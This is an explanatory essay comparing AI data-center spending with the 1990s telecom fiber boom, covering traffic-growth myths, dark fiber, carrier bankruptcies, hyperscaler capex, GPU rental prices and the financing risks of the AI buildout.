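# The comparison between AI data-center spending and the 1990s telecom fiber boom

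## What happened in the telecom fiber boom, and what did it leave behind?

Investors, economists and central bankers often compare today's spending on AI data centers with the fiber boom of the late 1990s, when telecom companies laid far more optical fiber than they could sell. Many of those companies went bankrupt, and the cheap capacity they left behind later carried internet traffic.

Both episodes center on capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, cables, servers and chips. Much of the AI capex goes to GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. The main buyers are hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out GPUs, also buy them and usually borrow heavily to do so. People who make the comparison fear an overbuild,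 meaning more capacity than customers will pay for at prices that cover its cost. Smith (2025), in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, called the telecom overbuild perhaps the most instructive parallel for AI, in a year when four technology companies had pledged $320 billion of capex.

### Deregulation, new carriers and borrowed money

An optical fiber is a strand of glass, thinner than a hair, that carries data as pulses of light. By the late 1980s, fiber was already the backbone of American long-distance calling, and a few companies led by AT&T, MCI and Sprint owned the national routes.

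In 1996 Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, which let local, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets. That same year, manufacturers released the first commercial systems for wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM), which multiplies a fiber's capacity by sending many colors of light through it at once. According to Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*, the busiest fibers of the mid-1990s ran at 2.5 gigabits per second. By 2002 a carrier could send 80 colors through a fiber at 10 gigabits per second each, 320 times as much. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (2003), Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that neither can be understood without the changes in technology and regulation.

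New carriers entered the market quickly. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, counted 19 national networks by 2001. Some had a head start because they already held routes where they could lay fiber. Qwest began as a division of the Southern Pacific Railroad, and Williams owned gas pipelines. Others had little besides a plan and access to lenders. Global Crossing, a startup, set out to build an undersea network for about $2.7 billion. When it collapsed, it had $7.6 billion of long-term debt and $14 billion of total liabilities (CNN Money, 2002). Industry debt had reached $650 billion by 2001, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*.

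Some of the credit came from equipment makers. Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, lent money to young carriers to buy its switches and optical gear. This is called vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees its customers to help them buy its products. The loans made Lucent's sales look healthy as long as the carriers survived. But the carriers could repay them only with revenue from traffic that had not yet arrived, and when a carrier failed, Lucent lost both the customer and the money it had lent.

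The new networks ran between the same cities and sold much the same thing, so their owners competed on price, which lowered prices but not the owners' interest payments. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reports that a ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 conversations cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million in June 2001. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, the Wall Street Journal's Yochi Dreazen put the average fall at 65% a year for two years, which leaves about an eighth of the starting price.

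Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after an accounting fraud of about $11 billion, in the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. By 2002 the sector had had more than 60 bankruptcies, according to *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* in Communications of the ACM. The collapse also hurt suppliers. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, lost $56 billion in one year, and Corning, the largest maker of fiber, idled plants and laid off 12,000 people.

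Telephone and internet customers kept paying their bills during the collapse. Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World* puts US telecom revenue at $190 billion in 1995, $302 billion in 2001 and $294 billion in 2002. The collapse hit the long-haul carriers, their lenders and their suppliers.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Carriers and their backers justified the construction mainly with the statistic that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days (or every three months, in a common variant). Dreazen traced it to UUNet, WorldCom's internet subsidiary. A 1997 white paper from the software company Inktomi quoted UUNet's chief scientist. The Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repeated the number in 1998, with WorldCom as their only source. Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, wrote in a book published in 2000 that data traffic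 had been doubling every 90 days. Two years later, he told Dreazen there was "just no way" enough traffic existed to justify the networks.

Competition made the number hard to check. When AT&T was a monopoly, it published traffic data because it needed regulators to approve its expansion plans. After the breakup, each carrier kept its data secret, so nobody knew the total.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated how fast internet traffic was growing. In *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), they found that traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996 as the web spread. In 1997 it went back to roughly doubling each year, and Odlyzko's later estimates show it staying near that rate through 2002.

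If internet traffic doubled every 100 days, as was popularly claimed, it would go through 3.65 doublings a year and be multiplied by about 12.6 each year. Odlyzko's figure was one doubling a year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000 times at the first rate and 16 times at the second. A carrier that planned on the popular claim in 1997 was therefore expecting about 1,500 times more internet traffic in 2001 than a carrier that planned on Odlyzko's figure.

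Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, showed that simple arithmetic was enough to disprove the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. The US internet backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, when the government still measured it. Doubling every three months until the end of 2000 would have multiplied that traffic by almost 17 million. Divided among 500 million users, a generous estimate, it would have averaged 1.5 million bits per second per user around the clock. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

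WorldCom's later defense was that the number had described network capacity, not traffic. Odlyzko had an answer to this as well (Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*). UUNet claimed that its capacity had to grow eightfold a year. Start from the roughly 250,000 miles of 622-megabit line it advertised around the end of 2000, work backward at that rate, and the company owned about one mile of it at the end of 1994. (Odlyzko's slide has an eighth of a mile, because it divides by eight once too often. One mile is absurd enough.)

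Odlyzko's own figures are also estimates. By "doubling" he meant growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year, and he called much of the evidence circumstantial because most internet providers kept their data private. The consulting firm RHK at one point estimated growth at 200% a year, but even that rate would multiply traffic only 81 times in four years, far short of 25,000 times. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer and by then a senior vice president at WorldCom, conceded in 2002 that traffic growth was never close to 1,000% a year.

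### Capacity up 500 times, demand up 4 times

Odlyzko (2002), in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, compared the growth of supply and demand on US long-distance networks from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. The miles of fiber in the ground grew about fivefold, and advances in wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) raised what each fiber could carry about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore rose around 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

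That last number is consistent with 16-fold growth in internet traffic because the internet was a small part of the network in 1997. Telephone calls took up 45% of the bandwidth, and private data lines, which companies leased mainly for their internal traffic, took up another 45%. Here is how much each part would grow if its 1997 growth rate held for four years.

| Use of the network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size four years later (1997 total = 100) |
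|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and similar data services | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Odlyzko said the industry made two mistakes. It assumed an astronomical growth rate for the internet, and then applied that rate to the whole network. At the end of 2000, American voice traffic was still larger than internet traffic, at 53,000 terabytes a month compared with 20,000 to 35,000, according to the chapter *Implications for the Long Distance Network*.

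The same arithmetic explains why so much building looked sensible to people who believed the claim. If the internet's tenth of the network had really grown 25,000-fold, it alone would have needed 2,500 times the entire capacity of 1997, and a 500-fold increase in capacity would have left a severe shortage. James Crowe, head of the carrier Level 3, made this argument to financial analysts in late 2000, saying that traffic was doubling every three or four months and the supply of fiber could not possibly keep up.

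Most of the 500-fold increase in capacity came from wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM). In aggregate, the fiber already in the ground in 1997 could have carried all the demand of 2001 many times over once its owners upgraded the equipment at the ends, though this didn't help newcomers that had no fiber of their own. Nobody had paid for 500 times the capacity, because most of it would exist only if someone bought the lasers and amplifiers to use it.

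### Why so much of the fiber was dark

Dark fiber is installed cable with no equipment sending data through it. Builders put in spare strands on purpose, though newspapers treated the share of dark fiber as a measure of folly. Most of the cost of a route is in acquiring the right of way and digging the trench, and the glass is cheap by comparison. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) explained that it made sense to lay cables of up to 432 strands, and to leave empty ducts beside them, to avoid digging the same trench twice. Carriers could add the expensive electronics later, a few wavelengths at a time. A route with 90% of its strands dark may have cost only a little more than the same route without the spare strands.

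So the dark share overstates the waste. It is also a slippery number, since the percentages in circulation measure different things:

- The most famous is 2.7%, which Dreazen took from the research firm TeleGeography in 2002 and described as the share of installed fiber in use. It can hardly be a count of strands. A few months later TeleGeography had about 10% of fibers carrying traffic, with 10% of the possible colors lit on each, which makes 1% of potential capacity. The 2.7% is probably a share of potential capacity as well.
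- The investment bank Merrill Lynch had a similar figure, 3%, for the share of available US capacity that active traffic filled on average. Its analysts told Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) that this ignored the roughly 40% of capacity that networks hold in reserve against failures, and also peak loads, which run far above the average. The normal level in the late 1980s had been about 15%.
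- Deseret News gave 5% as the share of fiber in the ground that was active in 2001, without saying who had counted.
- RHK's estimate of 5% to 15% compares internet traffic with the backbone capacity that carriers had already equipped.
- On 22 major routes between American cities, the consulting firm TeleChoice found 22% of fibers lit, or about 150 of an average 690, as Channel Futures (2001) reported.

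The RHK and Merrill Lynch figures are the most useful for judging waste. RHK measured use against capacity for which carriers had already bought the electronics, and most of that capacity sat idle too. Merrill's historical comparison suggests that utilization had fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level, which is bad but does not mean that 97% of the network was useless.

Some analysts concluded at the time that there was no glut. Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, quoted TeleChoice's Russ McGuire, who thought only four of the 22 routes were anywhere near a glut, and a Yankee Group analyst who expected some big carriers to run out of fiber within three years. They were right that fiber isn't wasted just because it is unlit, but prices over the next three years showed that they were wrong about the shortage.

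Fordahl reports that companies spent about $90 billion in five years on nearly 40 million miles of fiber in the United States. *Serious Problems and the Politicians Who Ignore Them*, from the advocacy group FreedomWorks, gives a similar figure of more than $100 billion for 1996 to 2000, plus hundreds of billions more for switches, routers and servers. Some later retellings say that the fiber cost $2 trillion, which would be nearly seven years of revenue for the entire US telecom industry. They probably confuse the cost of the fiber with the fall in telecom companies' market value, which FreedomWorks puts at $2 trillion.

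### Global Crossing's forecast and Hogendorn's routes

Global Crossing failed partly because other companies overestimated demand. It is an exception to the usual account of the crash, in which companies went broke because they themselves believed inflated growth rates. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, reports that Global Crossing's business plan correctly assumed demand would about double each year. He learned this as a consultant in the lawsuits after the crash. The company planned to sell transatlantic capacity to newcomers that the established telephone companies would otherwise overcharge. It expected rivals to have trouble getting undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits, but they did not. Many competitors entered the market, a lot of them inspired by the inflated growth rates, and drove prices far below what the plan required. Odlyzko also blames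 Global Crossing's land-based expansion, which is compatible with CNN Money's account that easy money led the company to build more than the world needed.

The second complication is that carriers built less than their route mileage suggests. Hogendorn used company filings, press releases and network maps to separate the routes each carrier had built from those it only had the right to use. Many carriers had bought or swapped "indefeasible rights of use", which are long leases, typically of 20 years, on duct space or unlit fiber in another company's route. Total route miles rose from about 104,000 in 1996 to 396,000 in 2001, but carriers owned only 53% of the 2001 total. Global Crossing owned none of the 20,000 route miles it advertised in the United States.

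In 2001, the industry was as fragmented as one with about 15 equal competitors when measured by total miles, which include swapped and leased fiber, or about 8 when measured by owned miles. Hogendorn then tested for preemption, where firms build early to take a market before others can, and found that it fit total miles fairly well but owned miles poorly. He concluded that entry was excessive in the swaps and leases, not in the physical building. On this view, prices collapsed because route owners were so willing to sell access to their future competitors.

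This corrects the idea that 19 companies dug 19 parallel trenches, but it is weaker as a defense of the digging that did take place. Owned route miles still doubled between 1996 and 2001, while the industry's inflation-adjusted revenue grew by about 27%. The study also doesn't cover how many strands went into each trench or how much they could carry, because route miles measure only the length of the trenches.

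### Who bought the networks, and how long the glut lasted

Bankruptcy wiped out debts but left the cables in place. Many carriers came out of court protection owing much less and kept selling service, which let them undercut rivals that had stayed solvent. Others were taken over. Level 3, one of the few to avoid bankruptcy, raised $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett to buy weaker competitors, and later bought the carrier Genuity and mothballed its network. Singapore Technologies Telemedia took control of Global Crossing. The steepest discount among the sales covered here was on a transatlantic cable that 360networks had built for $850 million, which sold for $18 million, or about 2% of its cost.

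Single strands of dark fiber also sold cheaply. Young (2005), in *Why the Glut In Fiber Lines Remains Huge*, found them reselling for an average of $350 to $400 a mile, and for as little as $35 on some routes. Comcast was assembling a national network to move television signals between its local cable systems (partly by leasing from Level 3), and universities, banks and small phone companies were buying their own lines. But equipping a line from New York to Los Angeles cost millions of dollars, and few organizations moved enough data to justify the expense.

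The glut therefore outlasted most predictions. Wired (2004) reported that long-distance bandwidth prices had fallen more than 90% in four years and were still roughly halving each year, even as world internet traffic doubled. In 2005 about 85% of US fiber was dark, and traffic filled less than 5% of total capacity, about the same as in 2001. Traffic had grown enormously since 2001, but better electronics kept adding capacity to the fibers already lit. Crowe told Young that conditions would improve within a few quarters, but carriers laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the decade, and US installation reached its highest level since 2000 only in 2011. Much of that fiber went to buildings and towns the boom had never reached, so the increase does not prove that the old long-haul routes had filled.

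Users benefited from all this. Between 2000 and 2010, high-speed home connections in the United States rose from 2 million to 74 million while the country's total telecom bill shrank, according to Fortune's *Telecom investors the 21st century's biggest chumps* (2011). The same article cites analyst Craig Moffett's estimate that American telecom networks destroyed nearly $200 billion of value for their investors in that time, though this includes cable, cellular and satellite companies as well as fiber.

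How much of the fiber laid during the boom ever carried data is unknown. Odlyzko's impression, from talking to people at the carriers, is that much of the fiber from around 2000 never did, because better fiber came on the market before anyone needed the old. Carriers had also commonly buried four ducts but pulled cable through only one, and at least some carriers later used the empty ducts for the new fiber.

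## Who compares the AI buildout to the fiber boom, and what do they claim?

People who compare AI with the fiber boom usually start with how much the technology companies are spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expect capex of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their third-quarter spending alone at more than $210 billion, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. That implies they spent about $250 billion in 2024, so annual spending would nearly triple in two years. By the third quarter of 2025, they were spending at a rate of more than $450 billion a year.

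| Company | 2026 capex, as expected in January | As expected in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |

Not all of this is AI spending. Amazon's figure covers the whole company, and ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026) reports that it includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. Amazon's capex in 2025 was $128 billion. Some of the increase comes from higher prices. Amazon raised its forecast by $20 billion mainly because memory chips had become more expensive. Meta's figure includes principal payments on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Microsoft's is for the calendar year, though its financial year ends in June, according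 to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

The total also omits a good deal of AI spending because it excludes Oracle, the neoclouds and most of the cost of buildings that the four companies will rent. Meta, for example, is funding only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers it will lease in Louisiana and Texas. Goldman Sachs separately estimated AI-related capex at about $765 billion for 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion by 2031, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026).

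The companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027. Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald extrapolates that the companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars.

Telecom companies never spent this much, even relative to the size of the economy. Publicly traded US telecom service companies had capex of $47 billion in 1995, $121 billion in 2000 and $49 billion in 2002, according to Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The 2000 peak was around 1.2% of that year's US GDP of about $10.3 trillion. The four technology companies' planned spending for 2026 is about 2.3% of a roughly $32 trillion GDP. The comparison is rough because the technology companies also build abroad and the telecom figure includes ordinary telephone and mobile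 networks. But even if a third of the 2026 spending were foreign or unrelated to AI, the rest would still be about 1.5% of GDP.

### Three different claims

People who compare the AI buildout to the fiber boom can mean different things. Some expect capacity to exceed paying demand, as it did on the long-haul fiber routes. Some expect the financing to fail when revenue disappoints, and lenders and suppliers to fail along with the builders. Others are more optimistic and expect investors to lose their money but society to keep something useful.

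A person can hold one of these views and reject another. Companies rich enough to absorb a bad investment can overbuild without going bankrupt, while a company that has borrowed heavily can fail even though demand grows as it predicted, as Global Crossing did. The optimistic view holds only if the assets still work after a crash and buyers want them.

### Mihaljevic's case for an overbuild without a collapse

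John Mihaljevic, chairman of the investors' network MOI Global, argued in April 2025 that the hyperscalers were repeating the mistake of the 1990s telecom carriers. His Latticework essay, *Are the Hyperscalers Turning Themselves into the Telecom Companies*, applies capital cycle theory from investing. High profits in an industry attract money, which pays for new capacity, and the capacity drives down prices and profits until companies stop investing or leave. Each company decides to invest as if its rivals would not add capacity too. In the 1990s every carrier assumed that a superior network would win it most of the traffic, so all of them built.

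Mihaljevic sees the same forces at work in AI. Cloud computing was so profitable that the hyperscalers lost their spending discipline, and no chief executive wants to tell the board that the company missed AI. Three to five hyperscalers compete in each region, and he sees no sign that they will hold back to protect prices. He expects computing power to become a commodity with thin margins, or some of it to sit idle. This could happen even if AI succeeds, because more efficient models might need fewer chips. His example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reportedly matched leading systems with much less hardware.

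Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a counterexample because it needed a lot of capital and became very profitable. Mihaljevic answers that AWS had Amazon as a guaranteed customer from the start, faced few early competitors, spent only tens of millions of dollars a quarter at first, and grew as customers signed up. He thinks AI companies are all building at the same time, ahead of customer demand.

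He accepts the comparison on overbuilding but mostly rejects it on financing failure, at least for the largest companies. Telecom stocks lost 80% to 90% of their value on average between 2000 and 2002, and he predicts nothing like that for the hyperscalers, which have other profits to fall back on. He also thinks the biggest winners may be companies that use the infrastructure without owning it, as Netflix did with broadband networks that telephone and cable companies had paid for.

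For telecom, he relies on the share of fiber that was still dark in 2005, which exaggerates the waste. The fall in bandwidth prices, which he also cites, is much better evidence that supply had outrun demand. On AI, he thought that GPU shortages were easing by late 2024, and he quoted a J.P. Morgan projection that five hyperscalers would spend $249 billion in 2026. Four of those companies now plan to spend almost three times that, and they report that they are still short of capacity. This is consistent with his theory, since shortages tempt companies to order too much. But because the theory fits both a shortage and a glut, investors can't use it to predict when the cycle will turn.

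### What the spenders say

Executives at these companies mostly respond to doubts about demand and money. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", as Chittum reports. Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, had told investors that even $220 billion of capex would leave the company unable to serve all the demand it had in 2026. On the October earnings call he conceded that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but said the opportunity wasn't arriving on that schedule and added, "We can fund this plan."

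Masayoshi Son of SoftBank went much further in late 2024, imagining an artificial superintelligence by 2035 that would need 200 million AI chips and $9 trillion of capital spending. He said even that sum might be too small. SoftBank soon became a lead partner in Stargate, a plan with OpenAI and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers.

All of them have an interest in the answer. Hood and Jassy need shareholders to accept that cash they might have received is going into data centers, and Son needed partners. James Crowe of Level 3 was in a similar position when he predicted a fiber shortage in 2000. But Crowe relied on a false growth rate, while Hood and Jassy are describing customers they can't fully serve now. This is stronger evidence of present demand than of demand in later years, partly because buyers in a shortage may place duplicate orders and cancel them once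 supply recovers. Wang and Chen raise this possibility for chips, and nothing obvious stops it from happening with rented computing power too.

### Which companies an AI bust would hit

Wang and Chen compare AI with earlier booms in railroads, electricity, radio, dot-com companies, telecom fiber, cloud computing and cryptocurrency. The cases don't all point the same way. Railroads were useful to society even where their investors overpaid, while the leading cloud companies earned durable profits from what they built. Telecom fiber, in their account, is the warning about debt and unused capacity, and they apply it mainly to data centers and networking. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry:

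- Makers of AI chips have real sales and high margins, but depend on a few very large customers.
- Cloud companies have strong finances, but some of their spending is defensive. They build to avoid losing customers to each other, and such capacity may earn very little.
- Data center developers risk borrowing for longer than their equipment will earn money.
- Developers of AI models are growing quickly, but the cost of running the models could eat up their revenue, and outsiders can see little of their finances.
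- Many companies that sell applications built on other companies' models have customers who could easily leave.

The financing claim is most plausible for the data center developers. Wang and Chen say that for AI infrastructure to pay for itself, each year's AI revenue has to cover the capex divided by the useful life of the equipment, the running costs, and a return on the capital invested. If a site has $10 billion of equipment that lasts six years and a 10% cost of capital, it needs about $2.7 billion a year on top of its running costs ($1.7 billion to recover the purchase price and $1 billion for the investors). If the equipment lasts three years, the site needs about $4.3 billion. An owner who took out a long loan expecting the equipment to last six years still owes the same amount if it lasts three.

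They see the same mismatch in the fiber boom, where the infrastructure turned out to be useful but "the capital structure and timing were often wrong". However, they sort companies by reasoning about each kind of business, not by applying the statistical tests for bubbles that the paper also describes. Their sorting may also make the safer parts of the industry look safer than they are, because chip makers' revenue comes from their customers' capital spending and is only as secure as those customers' plans. Corning and JDS Uniphase also had real sales during the fiber boom, until the carriers stopped buying.

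### Why some people welcome a bubble

The economist Carlota Perez gave the hopeful view its best-known form in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). As Ben Thompson describes her account in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* (November 2025), a major new technology first goes through an "installation phase", in which speculators pay for infrastructure that it needs but prudent investors would not have financed. After the bubble bursts, others use the infrastructure in a "deployment period" without having to earn back its cost. Perez found this pattern in the Industrial Revolution, railways, electricity and the automobile.

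Fiber fits the pattern well. Thompson writes that it "basically existed for free" after the bankruptcies, which slightly overstates the point because the buyers still had to pay to light it.

Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue in *Boom* (2024) that some bubbles can also help by coordinating people who have never met. They call these inflection bubbles, in which investors bet that the future will be radically different, and consider them far less damaging than bubbles like the one in subprime mortgages. In the 1990s, investments in different internet businesses made each other less risky. Internet providers and search engines made online shops more viable, and the shops supported businesses that relied on advertising. Those businesses produced free content, which gave people another reason to pay for an internet connection.

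Thompson calls the result "cognitive capacity", meaning the many inventions people make at once because they all expect the same future. For example, while competing with Netscape in 1999, Microsoft added a feature to its browser that let a web page update without reloading. The feature later let people do work in a browser that had once required Windows programs. Thompson contrasts this with virtual reality, where Meta had recorded $83.2 billion of costs against $10.8 billion of revenue since late 2020. He suspects that one company's budget was a poor substitute for many startups.

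There is an important gap in the coordination argument. Hobart and Huber's examples are of businesses that help each other, as shops help internet providers. But a shared belief also coordinates businesses that do the same thing. The inflated traffic forecasts of the 1990s drew in one carrier after another, and each new one made the others worse off. AI has both kinds of investment. A new power plant makes a data center more valuable, and a rival's data center makes it less so. (Hobart himself told Thompson that the book was "an exhortation", and it isn't an attempt to measure whether bubbles do more good than harm.)

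### Thompson's change of mind

In November 2025 Thompson had no doubt that AI was a bubble. OpenAI had signed deals worth $1.4 trillion while reporting $13 billion of revenue, and he thought a bust with many bankruptcies would almost certainly follow. He worried that the bubble might leave too little behind, because so much of the money was going into GPUs, which don't last long. He saw more promise in new chip factories and power plants. Hood and Jassy had both just said that their companies were short of power or of buildings to put chips in. Those shortages made him more hopeful, because they gave investors a reason to pay for things that last.

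By March 2026 he had decided that AI was not in a bubble after all. daily.dev's *Agents Over Bubbles*, a summary of his essay of the same name, cites AI agents as the main reason. Agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, carry out long tasks and check their own work. A chatbot needs a person to type each question, so the number of active users limits how much computing it consumes. One person can direct several agents at once, so a fairly small number of users can create enormous demand for computing. Companies also have a strong reason to pay for agents, which could reduce the cost of coordinating large staffs.

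Thompson also argued that agents work best when one company builds both the model and the software around it. Microsoft, for instance, built its Copilot Cowork product on Anthropic's Claude instead of making it work with any model. If he is right, models are not interchangeable, and OpenAI and Anthropic can charge enough to honor their commitments, which would address the fear that revenue will disappoint.

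This argument applies less well to the companies that own the data centers. Anthropic's model may be hard to replace even if the computing power Anthropic rents is as interchangeable as the carriers' fiber was. Strong demand in 2026 also doesn't rule out an overbuild later. Thompson himself said in November that the spending might still be meeting real demand, but that he expected companies to overshoot eventually.

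Marciniak also draws on Perez, but is more skeptical about what a bust would leave. He accepts that a transformative technology and an investment bubble can occur together, as they did with the internet. Among the differences he lists from the telecom boom, profitable companies are paying for much of the AI buildout and AI already has visible demand, which makes a telecom-style crash less likely. But AI chips also lose value quickly, and a data center's location or power contract may suit only its first owner. He concludes that history does not show that a crash is inevitable, or that all the infrastructure would remain valuable after one.

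He also worries that the public could pay for part of the loss. Utilities often have to build substations and power lines before they know how much electricity a data center will use. If the data center then closes or never opens, the utility's other customers may have to cover the cost, so Marciniak wants developers to bear a share of the risk from the start.

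## Do demand and financing in the AI buildout match the fiber boom?

Between 1999 and mid-2001, the price of a long-distance data line fell by about 85% because carriers had far more capacity than traffic. In late 2026, by contrast, GPU owners were raising their rental prices. Nebius, a neocloud, increased its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

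Nvidia described the same trend on its November earnings call, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically written Chinese news brief. Customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, an older generation, were paying about twice the original price. The newer B300 rented for over 60% more than at its launch. The Hopper price is the better evidence of scarcity, since renters with plenty of alternatives would give up old chips first. But Nvidia's claims need independent confirmation, because it sells more chips when buyers believe that old ones hold their value.

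Price indexes are harder to interpret. In mid-October the H100, the best-known Hopper chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In late November the B200 rose 4.7% in a week to $9.52 and the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Bandwidth prices fell 65% a year in the telecom bust, or about 2% a week, so a 5% move in one week doesn't show whether there is a shortage or a glut.

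Nvidia also said cloud providers were running at full capacity. This probably means customers have rented all the chips, not that the chips are always in use. A company that fears a shortage may rent more than it needs, and the provider still counts the extra chips as sold. Telecom carriers had a similar problem when they sold and swapped capacity among themselves, because these deals looked like demand until the expected customers failed to appear.

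### Anthropic's revenue and its $895 billion of commitments

One test of demand is whether customers pay for what the chips produce. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's report on the company's November 2 securities filing. Its operating loss was $567 million, so revenue covered about 97% of operating costs. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, for which it paid a premium to get capacity quickly. Telecom startups in 2001, by contrast, had plenty of cheap capacity available but too few customers.

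The counterargument is that real demand does not prevent a glut if capacity grows faster. Internet traffic also roughly doubled every year, right through the telecom bust. Builders are especially likely to build too much when growth slows from a very high rate. The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days was damaging because people kept using it after growth had slowed.

Anthropic's growth has slowed too. Revenue rose about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Over four quarters, the first rate would multiply revenue by 35 and the second by a little under 5. A supplier who planned for the first rate and got the second would have more than seven times the capacity it needed. A sensible supplier wouldn't extrapolate one quarter that far, but even a much smaller error would be expensive.

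The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is around 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet them if it keeps growing quickly or if the payments are spread over many years, but not if its sales stay flat. OpenAI's deals in November 2025 were much larger relative to its revenue.

These commitments reappear as order backlogs at the cloud companies, so a large backlog is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026, for instance, Microsoft reported $625 billion of contracted future revenue from business customers, about 45% of it from OpenAI. A take-or-pay contract, which obliges the customer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused, protects the seller only while the customer can pay.

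### Could cheaper computing do what WDM did?

WDM let carriers send far more data through fiber they had already buried. The closest parallels in AI are better software and smaller models that need fewer calculations, because both get more work out of chips already installed. New generations of GPUs are a weaker parallel because companies have to buy them and find the electricity to run them.

Efficiency is improving quickly. DoNews reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, said the cost of a token had fallen by nearly 60% since May. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and providers commonly charge for AI use by the token. Kress also said that cheaper tokens had increased the use of computing.

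A price cut can shrink or enlarge a market, depending on how much use rises. If the price falls by 60%, use has to rise to 2.5 times its previous level for total spending to stay the same. When use rises by more than that, greater efficiency increases spending, a result known as the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption.

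Long-distance bandwidth failed this test. With prices falling 65% a year, use had to rise 2.9 times a year to keep spending level. Odlyzko's estimate of fourfold growth over four years works out at only 1.4 times a year. At those rates, what customers would pay for all the traffic at current prices halved every year. (The price and traffic figures cover slightly different periods, so this is a rough calculation.)

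So far, demand for AI has grown fast enough to outweigh any price cuts and efficiency gains. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, and that figure already reflects any price cuts. GPU rents have also risen, which suggests that extra use has more than absorbed the efficiency gains, since owners would otherwise have had spare chips.

But use has to keep growing very fast. If the cost of a token fell 60% every six months, entirely because of better software, installed chips could do about 100 times as much work after two and a half years. WDM took about four years to raise the capacity of a fiber that much. Use would need to grow 100-fold to keep those chips busy, and by more if new ones were added. Thompson's point that one person can direct several agents at once is a reason to think such growth is possible, but it doesn't imply that use will always keep pace with capacity.

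### How shortages of power and chips slow an overbuild

Carriers could overbuild cheaply because extra strands of fiber cost little once the trench was open. Spare capacity in a data center full of GPUs is far more expensive. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, around two-thirds of it for computing equipment. An idle campus therefore wastes far more money than an unused strand of fiber, which also gives companies much more reason to hesitate before building one.

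A company that wants a new data center may not be able to build one, because sites, power connections and chips are all scarce. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. Spending on these and later projects would equal about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecom booms. Delays in getting power could keep actual spending well below this, and would give companies time to notice weak demand and cancel projects.

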